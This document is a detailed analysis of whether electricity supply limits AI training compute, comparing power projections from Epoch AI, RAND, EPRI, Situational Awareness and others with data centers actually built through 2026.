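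The existing grid could serve 76 GW of new demand with cuts of 0.25%, and 98 GW with cuts of 0.5%, according to Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy. A cut of 0.25% equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, or 44 hours at half power. Doubling the cuts added only 29% to the demand the grid could serve, because each further gigawatt pushes total demand above the old peak in more hours.

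CSIS wrote in the same year that the country had effectively no spare capacity. Both claims can be true, because CSIS was considering users who need full power when demand peaks, whereas Norris and colleagues assumed that new users would draw less power at those times.

Using the earlier estimate of $3 billion a year for the servers in a 1 GW site, losing 0.25% of their working time directly costs only about $7.5 million. Batteries or backup generators would add to that cost but could keep the servers running. Operators can also delay less urgent jobs or slow the chips down instead of turning them off. Some readers of Hyperdimensional doubted that a company would interrupt a major training run. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a pause need not ruin the run, but it delays everything that depends on the result.

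The 76 GW figure is an upper estimate of what the country could connect quickly. It adds up regional totals without accounting for whether the lines to a given site have room. It also assumes that existing plants will remain available and that every new user will cut back when asked. Frank notes that planners won't give credit for flexibility they can't verify, and that they often lack the data and controls to verify it. EPRI is running trials with Google, Nvidia, several utilities and others to develop the necessary methods.

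If grid upgrades are the slowest step, a developer could save years by agreeing to cut demand, because the data center could then start without the upgrades. This option is probably worth more to AI companies than any discount on their electricity bills, because they lose so much by waiting. The time saved depends on local rules. FERC has approved special procedures for large users in SPP, the grid operator for part of the central United States, but such terms are not yet available everywhere.

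### Building abroad

A company can also look for power in another country. Saudi Arabia and Bahrain already supply aluminum smelters that use 1.2 GW and 1.6 GW, about as much as the largest AI campuses. OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW data center in Abu Dhabi in 2025, as part of a planned 5 GW campus. A government that controls the utility and wants the project can decide quickly, but it still has to order turbines and transformers from many of the same manufacturers that supply other countries.

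The time saved by building abroad varies by country, and nobody has a reliable average. The extra costs include long-distance network links, new local staff and stronger security for the chips and models. Under American export controls, the company may also need a license to ship the most advanced chips, which the government can refuse or grant with conditions.

### Splitting a training run across sites

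Finding ten sites with 1 GW of power each is easier than finding one with 10 GW, but the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. Epoch AI designed a 10 GW training run to find out whether sites far apart could exchange data quickly enough.

The design uses 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and puts a data center near each one. A 4,800 km ring of fiber-optic cable connects the data centers. Together, they hold about 3.7 million AI chips and could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

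Each site has a copy of the model and works on part of a batch of training text. It calculates how the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, should change to improve its predictions. The sites then combine their results, update their copies and start on the next batch. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, Epoch AI estimated that the run would need about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, each exchange has to take less than about a quarter of a second:

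signal delay = 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 0.024 seconds

transfer time = 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ÷ 6 quadrillion bits per second = 0.19 seconds

The total is about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The link would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimated that the whole network would cost $410 million. The data centers would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to that cost.

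The calculation is good evidence that communication between sites would not prevent a 23-site training run. Google has already trained a model across several nearby data centers, and Nvidia has tested training between two sites 1,000 km apart. A 23-site run would use the same method on a much larger scale, with more equipment that could fail and permits to obtain in many states.

The power supply is less certain. Epoch AI treats the idle plants as a sign of spare capacity nearby and does not expect all 23 to be available. Many are idle because they exist to meet peak demand. The one with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, produces about 2% of what it could in a year. If such plants ran all the time, they would need far more fuel and might exceed their air-permit limits. On the hottest days, other customers would need their output too, so the data centers would probably have to cut back.

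Splitting the training run across sites does not guarantee a faster connection either. Epoch AI reports that requests above 200 MW take over 55 months to process, and every site in its design exceeds that size. The figure may describe power plants rather than data centers, since it matches the median wait for plants in 2023. Either way, any time saved would come from choosing places with spare capacity and from utilities being more willing to serve a 400 MW customer than a 10 GW one. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single sites until they can't get enough power for them.

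### What power purchase agreements deliver

Technology companies often announce power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy a plant's output. They signed about 40% of all corporate agreements for renewable power in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. The contract fixes a price and gives the plant's owner a reliable income, which can help finance construction. But the electricity normally goes into the shared grid, so the data center still needs its own grid connection. The plant may be hundreds of kilometers away and produce most of its power at different times of day from when the data center needs it.

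A contract to buy power from an existing plant adds no generation. If the plant is new, how much it adds at peak hours depends on the type of plant. Meta arranged to buy 1.5 GW of solar power for its 2 GW data center in Louisiana. Under PJM's factor for solar, that would count as about 0.2 GW at peak hours. The project also depends on new gas plants, which can run at night.

Restarting a closed nuclear reactor adds power that is available day and night. Microsoft agreed to buy power from the 835 MW Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Constellation, which owns the reactor, planned in 2025 to restart it by 2028. The 800 MW Palisades plant in Michigan was due to restart as early as October 2025, and the owner of the 600 MW Duane Arnold plant in Iowa was considering a restart. CSIS found that the other retired American reactors were too far into dismantling to restart. Together, the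 three plants would provide about 2.2 GW, or 3% of the 74 GW that Berkeley Lab projects American data centers will draw on average in 2030.

Owners can also modify working reactors to produce more power. Constellation planned to spend $800 million to add 135 MW at two plants in Illinois, and the industry's trade association estimates that such changes could add 3 GW or more nationwide.

New reactors are further from supplying power. CSIS expected the first few small modular reactors around 2030 but no significant contribution to the country's supply until the mid-2030s. These reactors are smaller than ordinary ones, and their developers hope to build many copies at a lower cost. In 2026, data-center operators had conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of them, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. The operators have to buy only if the developer succeeds, so they take on little risk.

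## Compute projections since 2024 that include power

From mid-2024, forecasters began to include power in projections of AI computing. Some projected compute as before and then calculated how many gigawatts it would require. Others estimated how much power developers could get and capped compute to match. Forecasters can also count power as one of the developer's costs.

Requirement, cap and cost projections give different results when power is short. Suppose the largest training run of 2030 would need 10 GW and the developer can get only 5 GW. A requirement projection still gives 10 GW, perhaps with a warning that the power will be hard to find. A projection with a cap cuts the run by half. A cost projection treats the shortage as a higher price for power. If power normally adds 20% to the cost of the chips and its price doubles, the same budget buys about 14% less compute. Only the cap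 covers the case in which nobody can deliver the other 5 GW in time.

### How much power AI would need

*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, is an early projection of how much power AI training clusters would require. He started from the cluster that trained GPT-4, which he put at about 10,000 H100 equivalents. He assumed it would grow by half an order of magnitude a year, the trend in training compute, and need one kilowatt per H100 equivalent throughout. In his projection, the 2030 cluster would have 100 million H100 equivalents, cost more than $1 trillion and need 100 GW, over 20% of American electricity production.

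In April 2025, Epoch AI reached a much lower figure using data on about 500 AI supercomputers that companies and governments had built. It fitted trends to 57 that had ranked in the world's top ten when they started running. The number of chips in these systems grew 1.6-fold a year, hardware cost 1.9-fold and power about twofold. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 MW. If the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW.

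| Year | Situational Awareness: H100 equivalents | Power | Epoch AI: H100 equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 MW | 15,000 (actual) | 40 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | 25,000 (actual) | 40 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | 500,000 | 600 MW |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | 3 million | 2 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | 20 million | 9 GW |

The two figures for 2030 differ by a factor of 11. Cluster size accounts for a factor of five and efficiency for a factor of about 2.2. Epoch AI's trend implies 450 watts per H100 equivalent by then, while Aschenbrenner expected only limited efficiency gains once chips were fully specialized for AI. His growth rate also assumes that training runs don't get longer, so the cluster has to grow as fast as training compute.

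Aschenbrenner called power probably the biggest constraint on the supply side, and wrote that "Where do I find 10GW?" had become a favorite topic of conversation in San Francisco. He didn't lower his projection to account for this constraint, because he thought the United States could supply the power with natural gas. The gas fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough fuel to generate almost 150 GW. Supplying another 100 GW would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months at three wells a month each. He estimated that the power plants would cost about $100 billion and take about two years to build.

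Aschenbrenner's argument about fuel is convincing, but his case that enough turbines could be built is weak. He admitted that building them "wouldn't be trivial", and a turbine ordered in 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030.

The supercomputer study compared its three trends with what suppliers could provide. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of 2030 production. Spending $200 billion on hardware and about $90 billion on the data center seemed possible, given OpenAI's plan to spend up to $500 billion on its Stargate project over four years. But no industrial site had ever used 9 GW, and Epoch AI concluded that power would probably be the main constraint. It thought a 2 GW system would probably be feasible in 2028 and expected developers to split later runs across several sites. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so adding more of the largest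 systems could change the trends.

Epoch AI's 9 GW figure and its 2024 projection of roughly 6 GW for the largest run of 2030 imply nearly the same power for a given amount of computation. At 39% utilization, with 8-bit numbers and a run of 216 days, the 9 GW machine would perform about 2.9 × 10^29 FLOP. It would therefore need 3.1 GW per 10^29 FLOP, compared with 2.9 GW in the earlier calculation.

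Two of the supercomputer researchers, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, had worked on *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, a similar projection that the RAND Corporation published in January 2025. In 2021, Heim had thought it fair to leave energy costs out of compute estimates. RAND projected power demand for all AI data centers from the growth in chip supply. Its totals were 21 GW in 2025, 68 GW in 2027 and up to 327 GW in 2030, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the UN's International Telecommunication Union. It also projected that a single training site could need 1 GW in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

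EPRI, working with Epoch AI, published lower totals in August 2025. One of its methods starts from the computing capacity of installed Nvidia chips, which was growing 2.3-fold a year. Dividing by annual efficiency gains of 1.4-fold leaves power growing 1.64-fold a year, from 10 GW in 2025 to about 120 GW in 2030. Assuming faster growth in chip production, 70% a year, gives 140 GW. EPRI assumed that half of the capacity would be in the United States, or more than 50 GW.

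RAND's 327 GW is more than twice EPRI's highest figure here, although its total grows at almost the same rate after 2025, about 73% a year. Most of the gap of almost 200 GW in 2030 comes from baselines that are about a year apart. RAND estimated 10.7 GW for the beginning of 2025 and expected capacity to double during the year, whereas EPRI used 10 GW for 2025.

EPRI projected that the largest single run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028, rising to 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Epoch AI noted that the lower end was consistent with data centers that companies had already announced. Among Washington policy institutes, IFP wrote that staying at the frontier would likely require 5 GW clusters within five years, and the highest scenario in CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* has data centers for generative AI adding 83.7 GW to the American grid by 2030.

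Apart from Aschenbrenner's, the projections for a single site or training run in 2030 fall between 4 and 16 GW. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because RAND took its growth rate for chips from Epoch AI, EPRI relied on Epoch AI's data, and some people worked on more than one of the studies. If the trend in AI computing changes, most of these projections will be wrong in the same direction.

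### From national capacity to one training run

In its August 2024 study, Epoch AI also asked how much power a developer could get. It estimated the supply for one training run spread across the United States in four steps:

1. American data centers drew a little over 20 GW on average. They typically use between 40% and 60% of their rated capacity, so the total capacity was 33 to 50 GW. Epoch AI took 40 GW as its central estimate.
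2. Capacity had grown about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023, and developers planned 32% a year for 2024 and 2025. Utilities and analysts mostly forecast 10% to 17% for later years. Epoch AI used a range of 10% to 30% with a central value of 15%, which turns 40 GW into about 90 GW by 2030.
3. Ordinary internet services and other non-AI work used about 37 GW of the capacity. At 8% growth a year, they would need about 60 GW in 2030. That leaves 30 GW for AI, ten times the 3 GW at the end of 2023.
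4. The leading company's largest run could use 26% of the AI capacity, which gives about 8 GW.

AI gets only the data-center capacity left over from other uses, so the power available for the largest training run depends heavily on how fast total capacity grows. If total capacity grows 10% a year, it reaches 71 GW in 2030, of which AI gets 11 GW and the largest run about 3 GW. At 30% a year, the total is 193 GW and the largest run gets about 35 GW, which is 12 times as much power for the run from 2.7 times as much total capacity. If non-AI use grows 11% a year instead of 8%, the central estimate for the largest run falls from 8 GW to about 5.5 GW. Companies could also take capacity away from other services if AI paid better, a possibility Epoch AI mentioned but left out of its central calculation.

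After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI estimated a power supply of 2 to 45 GW for a distributed training run. It estimated 1 to 5 GW for a single campus. Northern Virginia, with nearly 300 data centers, had about 5 GW of capacity and might reach 10 GW by 2030, so one campus was unlikely to get much more than half of the region's future capacity.

Epoch AI derived this cap from forecasts of data-center growth, not from a physical limit on what the country could build, and called the result "arguably conservative" for that reason. A utility that expects 10% growth may be able to deliver more if customers ask and pay for it. The forecasts could also prove too high if transformers or power lines arrive late. More recent projections are much higher. Goldman Sachs expects American data-center capacity to reach about 95 GW by the end of 2027, three years before Epoch AI's central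 estimate reaches 90 GW.

The ranges come from thousands of combinations of inputs, and Epoch AI correlated some of the inputs so that they would vary together. Two of these correlations seem to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI reasoned that developers would train for longer if power was scarce, so slow growth in power should go with long training runs. But the published correlation between power growth and run length is positive, at 0.5, so slow growth goes with short runs. The correlation between chip production and run length has the same problem. If the simulation used the published signs, the ranges for power and chips are probably somewhat too wide.

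### Four ceilings for 2030

Epoch AI converted the power supply into FLOP and did the same for three other possible limits.

| Limit | Largest training run possible in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30, median 9 × 10^29 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

The scarce inputs for chips were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the high-bandwidth memory itself. Silicon wafers were less of a constraint, since the 2 million H100s that analysts expected Nvidia to ship in 2024 would take only about 5% of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's capacity for chips of that generation. Epoch AI projected that AI chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with the expansion of packaging and memory. In the median case, the leading developer could use about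 100 million H100 equivalents for training in 2030. A training run that followed the existing trend would need almost 20 million.

The data limit depends on the amount of available text, images and video. Developers measure data in tokens, which are short pieces of text or their equivalent in other media. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web had 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as many. A developer who uses 30 times as much data would normally also make the model 30 times larger, so compute could rise about 900-fold, to 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images and video would allow more. Because compute grows with the square of the data, a 50-fold uncertainty in tokens becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty in FLOP. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which AI models generate. Using it might remove the limit but would roughly double the compute needed.

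Latency matters because training has to finish one batch of data before starting the next. Each batch passes through the model's layers in order, and the chips exchange results at every layer. A larger model has more layers and needs more data, so the delays add up until the run can't finish in a reasonable time. Developers can use fewer, larger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra data in a batch adds little.

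On the central estimates, power could be the tightest limit and still allow the trend to continue to 2030. Epoch AI's trend run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 5.7 GW, so 8 GW is enough for a run of about 2.8 × 10^29. The median chip supply would allow 9 × 10^29, but a run of that size would need about 26 GW, so a developer with 8 GW could use less than a third of those chips. The latency limit is higher still. The data limit might be tighter than power if the lowest estimates of usable data are right, but its central range extends much higher.

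However, a run of 2.8 × 10^29 FLOP is only 1.4 times the trend, and compute growing fourfold a year would use up that margin in about three months. On these figures, growth in the compute used for the largest run would have to slow soon after 2030 unless developers found more power.

Whether power or chips would be the tighter limit also depends on how fast data-center capacity grows. For one training run to get 26 GW, total American capacity would have to grow from 40 GW to about 160 GW in 2030, or about 26% a year. If it grew faster, chips would be the tighter limit at Epoch AI's median. Epoch AI considered growth rates of up to 30%, and developers planned even faster growth for 2024 and 2025. The study supports describing power as "likely to bind first" in the central case, but it doesn't support a stronger claim.

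Epoch AI also thought that power might be easier to expand than chip production. Many companies can build power plants, whereas a few manufacturers control packaging and advanced chips. Epoch estimated that energy suppliers could add 100 GW if they planned three to five years ahead. The cap therefore reflects suppliers' plans in 2024, and it could rise somewhat if AI companies paid for new plants early enough.

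### When money can buy the power

In the same study, Epoch AI calculated what it would cost if AI developers had to pay for all the power plants. A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. An H100 needs 1.7 kilowatts, so its share of a plant costs about $1,500 to $4,000. Electricity over the chip's life adds about $2,000. At the high end, the total is $6,000, or 20% of the chip's $30,000 price. Epoch AI expected this share to rise to 40% by 2030, because chips would become cheaper faster than they became more efficient.

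A 40% surcharge would hardly change a long-term forecast, because spending on training runs was growing about 2.5-fold a year and a developer would reach the higher budget less than five months later. Forecasters had reasoned similarly before 2024 when they treated electricity as a small expense. Epoch AI accepted this reasoning only if developers could keep adding power at the current price. It doubted they could, because grid connections, transformer deliveries and permits were slow, so it assumed that power supply would stay within existing forecasts.

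Delays can limit compute growth even if developers eventually get all the power they want. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a company waits for more compute at each level of spending. Below $30 million, a company can rent chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. A very large data center or a power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years.

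Longer waits for new systems could slow growth. Suppose a company wants each system to be ten times larger than the last and orders it only after the previous one is running. Its compute could grow 100-fold a year if the wait is six months, but only 2.5-fold a year if the wait is two and a half years. Companies in practice order the next system before the last one is finished, so the slowdown should be milder. But they then have to commit more money before they know whether the previous investment paid off, and a company that becomes more cautious may fall behind the trend even if it is never refused a grid connection.

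### Power in newer takeoff models

*GATE* (2025) is Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the world economy. As in Davidson's model, automation enlarges the economy, which funds more compute. A planner in the model divides output among consumption, computing equipment, research and other capital. Expanding capital quickly incurs adjustment costs, so doubling the stock of data centers in one year costs more than doubling it in five. These costs can represent construction delays in a general way. But the planner can still pay to expand faster, which a developer waiting for a transformer often can't do.

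The overview of GATE also lists "energy limitations" among the constraints on technological progress, along with the environmental effect of heat from very large amounts of computation. That heat would matter only if computers used far more electricity than the world produces today. Together, these constraints suggest distant physical limits more than a shortage of grid connections in 2028. Users can change the model's limit on hardware efficiency and the strength of its adjustment costs, so those who expect power to be scarce can slow the growth of compute at least indirectly.

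Power is a more explicit part of the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. This growth of about 2.25-fold a year combines a 1.65-fold annual increase in the number of chips, limited by packaging and memory, with a 1.35-fold annual increase in performance for a given chip size.

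Dean then calculates the power these chips need. The requirement falls from 1.3 kilowatts per H100 equivalent in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027. For the last year of the forecast, the arithmetic is:

29 GW at the end of 2026 + 60 million new H100 equivalents × 0.55 kilowatts = 62 GW

The leading company uses about 10 GW of the projected 62 GW. Energy is also part of the cost of owning an H100 equivalent, which falls from $50,000 to $15,000 over the same period. Dean's forecast therefore treats power as a requirement and a cost, while packaging and memory determine how fast compute grows. The forecast would still project 62 GW if utilities could deliver only 40 GW.

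About 50 GW of the AI data centers would be in the United States, or roughly 3.5% of the 1,350 GW that Dean expects American power plants to have in 2027. Total capacity is a poor test of supply because existing customers already need much of it at peak hours. Dean expects total capacity to increase by only 70 GW, and the AI data centers alone would need most of an increase that size.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in December 2025. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had argued in 2022 that energy mattered only if the constraint was "taut". The model extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, then simulates how automated research would speed up progress. The explanation of the model lists energy as one reason the trend might bend downward, along with limits on chip production, investment and recruitment.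 A power shortage would thus slow growth in the inputs to AI research, and its effect would be hard to separate from those of the other three limits.

Such a slowdown may have a modest effect before AI can automate research, because software produces most of the progress in most of the model's simulations. The effect could grow afterward, because once AI does the coding, the limited supply of compute for experiments slows the project and each additional automated programmer contributes less.

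Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, adjusted its takeoff results for factors it leaves out. The model gave a 43% probability that AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence in less than three years, and he raised this to 60%. One of his main reasons was that AI might also automate hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. That could plausibly speed up takeoff, but the additional chips would need power within the same three years, which could slow it. A full account would include both effects, and it isn't obvious which would be larger.

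Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends Dean's approach to 2031 and also draws on announced data-center projects. By 2026, AI companies were stating their plans in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-center capacity in 2025 and expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI's capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year.

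Forecasters can also use the power available to AI companies to estimate their compute. Some outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, 2.5 to 3 times as much as a year earlier. Because chips also become more efficient, Epoch AI put the growth in the two companies' computing capacity at about fourfold. Planned power capacity may not be available on time, but forecasters who start from sites and their power supplies can revise their estimates when a site is late.

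### The projections compared

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they should be compared only within the same type of quantity.

| Date | Projection | Quantity projected | Role of power | Figure for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Situational Awareness | Largest training cluster | Requirement | 100 GW |
| August 2024 | Epoch AI | Largest feasible training run | Cap | About 8 GW for a distributed run (range 2 to 45); 2 × 10^29 FLOP feasible |
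| January 2025 | RAND, as reported by ITU and TweakTown | All AI data centers; one training site | Requirement | Up to 327 GW; 8 GW |
| March 2025 | *GATE* | Automation and economic growth | General energy limits and adjustment costs | Depends on the user's settings |
| April 2025 | Epoch AI | Leading AI supercomputer | Requirement | 9 GW |
| April 2025 | Dean | World stock of AI chips | Requirement and cost | Ends in 2027, at 62 GW |
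| August 2025 | EPRI | Largest training run; all AI data centers | Requirement | 4 to 16 GW; more than 100 GW |
| December 2025 | *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Dates of AI milestones | One of several reasons for slower growth in inputs | Main results are dates |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, citing OpenAI's forecast | OpenAI's data-center capacity | Measure of planned compute | Ends in 2027, at perhaps 12 GW |

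## What was built from 2024 to 2026, and whether power was the limit

Most of these projections run to 2030, but by late 2026 developers had finished enough sites to check the projections for the early years. AI companies got more power than most forecasters had expected. But they also paid extra for it and waited for it, and at least one had chips it could not power, so the amount they built does not by itself show whether power was the binding constraint.

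### The largest sites

In November 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by IT power, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, xAI's second site in Memphis, had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. Given the usual error in these estimates, any of the three could be the largest.

The table shows how the record for computing capacity rose. The figures up to May 2026 come from Epoch AI's site data, and the last is derived from Epoch AI's later comparison of Colossus 2 with a Chinese site.

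| Date | Largest site by computing capacity | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | About 1.2 million |

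Four companies held the record within a little over two years, at sites in Tennessee, Indiana, Georgia and Ohio, so the growth did not depend on one unusually well-supplied utility.

The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach about 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW that year, and three other sites have planned capacities of 1,500 to 1,750 MW. Fairwater would be 2.2 times the size of the largest site in November 2026, about 18 months earlier. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every ten months, it would grow 3.5-fold in that time, to about 3,600 MW.

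That gap could be an early sign of a power limit, but it is weak evidence. Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started, and its *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a developer could still start a bigger one in time.

### Stargate against its plan

In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion program. OpenAI promised to secure 10 GW of American capacity by 2029. In April 2026, the company announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had already passed this total and had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days.

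Most of the "secured" capacity was not running. In the same month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) used satellite images and company documents to check the program's seven American sites and found that only Abilene was running. Epoch AI first estimated its capacity at 0.6 GW, then corrected this to 0.3 GW six days later, about 3% of what OpenAI had secured. OpenAI had nevertheless trained its GPT-5.5 model there.

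| Site | Planned facility power | Main power source | Latest reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid | 824 MW of IT power in November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | Close to opening in September 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Foundations in February 2026, then permit and pipeline delays |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site, type unknown | Frame of first building in March 2026 |
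| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid | Foundations in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid | Foundations in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Grid | No large data center visible in February 2026 |

Abilene grew quickly after April. At a peak PUE of 1.4, its 824 MW of IT power means the whole facility would draw about 1.15 GW, nearly all of the planned 1.2 GW. Epoch AI had projected completion in the third quarter of 2026, so the site was at most a few months late. OpenAI had planned to expand it to 2.1 GW but moved that capacity to other locations. Microsoft then took the neighboring 900 MW site.

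The schedule for the rest of the program is mostly untested. *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (Axios, September 2025) reported a plan for 7 GW within three years. Epoch AI projects that five of the sites will be completed in late 2028, only slightly later than planned. To meet those dates, the partners would have to add about 8 GW in two years, after adding a little over 1 GW in the first two.

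### Chips sold and chips running

The sites in Epoch AI's database hold 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, by its September 2026 estimate. Chip sales give a fuller count. Epoch AI estimated that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need 30 GW of power, which is about the peak demand of New York State.

But this is the power those chips would need if owners ran all of them at full load at once. Some were still in warehouses, in transit or waiting for a finished building, and some older ones had probably failed or gone out of use. The estimate also extrapolates some of the sales in the last quarter of 2025. It would be higher if it included smaller manufacturers such as Cerebras and Groq, but Epoch AI does not expect them to make much difference.

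Nobody publishes a count of installed chips, but their power needs can be estimated from sales by allowing for the delay before chips start running. The power needed for newly sold chips has been growing about 1.8-fold a year. If the whole stock grew at that rate and chips started running six months after sale, the running chips would have needed about 22 GW at the end of 2025. The figure would be lower if chips waited longer for buildings with power.

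### How the earlier projections did

Epoch AI's 2024 study projected that American AI data-center capacity would rise from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030. It gave no figure for 2025, but growth at a constant percentage rate between those two points gives about 6 GW at the end of that year. The study's own method, which subtracts non-AI computing from total capacity, gives nearly 10 GW.

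The sales figure is worldwide, so the comparison should use only the American share. EPRI assumed that share was half, and Dean's forecast put about four-fifths of capacity in the United States. Applying those shares to 22 to 30 GW gives 11 to 24 GW. Both figures already include cooling and other facility power, so neither needs adjusting for overhead.

Supply therefore probably exceeded the 2024 path, perhaps by a factor of two. Even with the six-month delay, the path would be right only if the United States hosted less than 45% of the running chips. If American capacity keeps growing 1.8-fold a year, it will pass 30 GW between mid-2026 and late 2027, about three years earlier than the path projected. The utility and analyst forecasts behind the path's cap were too low.

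| Projection | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | Largest cluster in 2026: 1 million H100 equivalents, 1 GW | Colossus 2: about 1.2 million, 1.3 GW of facility power |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | US AI capacity at the end of 2025: 6 to 10 GW | 11 to 24 GW |
| RAND, January 2025 | World AI capacity in 2025: 21 GW | 22 to 30 GW at the end of the year |
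| RAND, January 2025 | First 1 GW training site in 2028 | Three sites of about 1 GW or more in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, April 2025 | Leading system in 2026: 500,000 H100 equivalents, 600 MW | Colossus 2, about twice as large |
| Dean, April 2025 | 19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025; 29 GW a year later | 20 million; up to 30 GW a year early |
| EPRI, August 2025 | World AI capacity: 10 GW in 2025, 16 GW in 2026 | 22 to 30 GW at the end of 2025 |

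Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026 in *Situational Awareness* were the closest for a single site, but he projected a 10 GW cluster in 2028, and Fairwater Wisconsin will need only about 2.7 GW, including cooling. Dean was almost exactly right about the number of chips but greatly underestimated how much power they would need.

The single-cluster comparisons assume that a whole site works as one machine. Epoch AI lists xAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, so developers may never have used all of it for one training run. Projections of the largest training run's power use, such as EPRI's 1 to 2 GW by 2028, therefore can't be checked against the size of a campus.

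Some forecasts cannot be checked yet. Anthropic projected in July 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. At 1.8-fold annual growth, the country would reach that level between early 2027 and mid-2028. IFP's five-gigawatt clusters and the 2030 power limit in Epoch AI's supercomputer study are further off.

Companies that built more data-center capacity than forecast might have built even more if they could have connected it to power sooner. Testing whether power limited them requires evidence about what they were short of.

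### Chips without powered buildings

The clearest sign of a power limit would be chips sitting idle for lack of electricity. CSIS wrote in 2025 that the largest cloud companies could not power the chips they already had. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the same of his own company late that year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*, he said on a podcast that the supply of chips was not his problem: "I don't have warm shells to plug into".

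A warm shell is a data-center building that already has power and cooling. Nadella said the difficulty was finishing buildings fast enough near power. This shortage of powered sites may have come from slow construction or slow utilities as much as from too few power plants. Nadella did not say how many chips were idle or for how long.

Microsoft had also caused part of the shortage. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers, reports in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* that the company had paused much of its data-center construction about a year earlier and slowed its commitments to OpenAI. The firm put the slowdown in Microsoft's own building program at 1.5 GW. Given normal construction times, the paused buildings would otherwise have been ready at about the time Nadella spoke.

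The company then bought a lot of power. In April 2026 it opened the first part of Fairwater Wisconsin, with computing capacity equivalent to about 450,000 H100s. It took the 900 MW site at Abilene, where Epoch AI expects computing to begin in September 2027. It also signed contracts in 2026 for more than 5 GW of on-site generation, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

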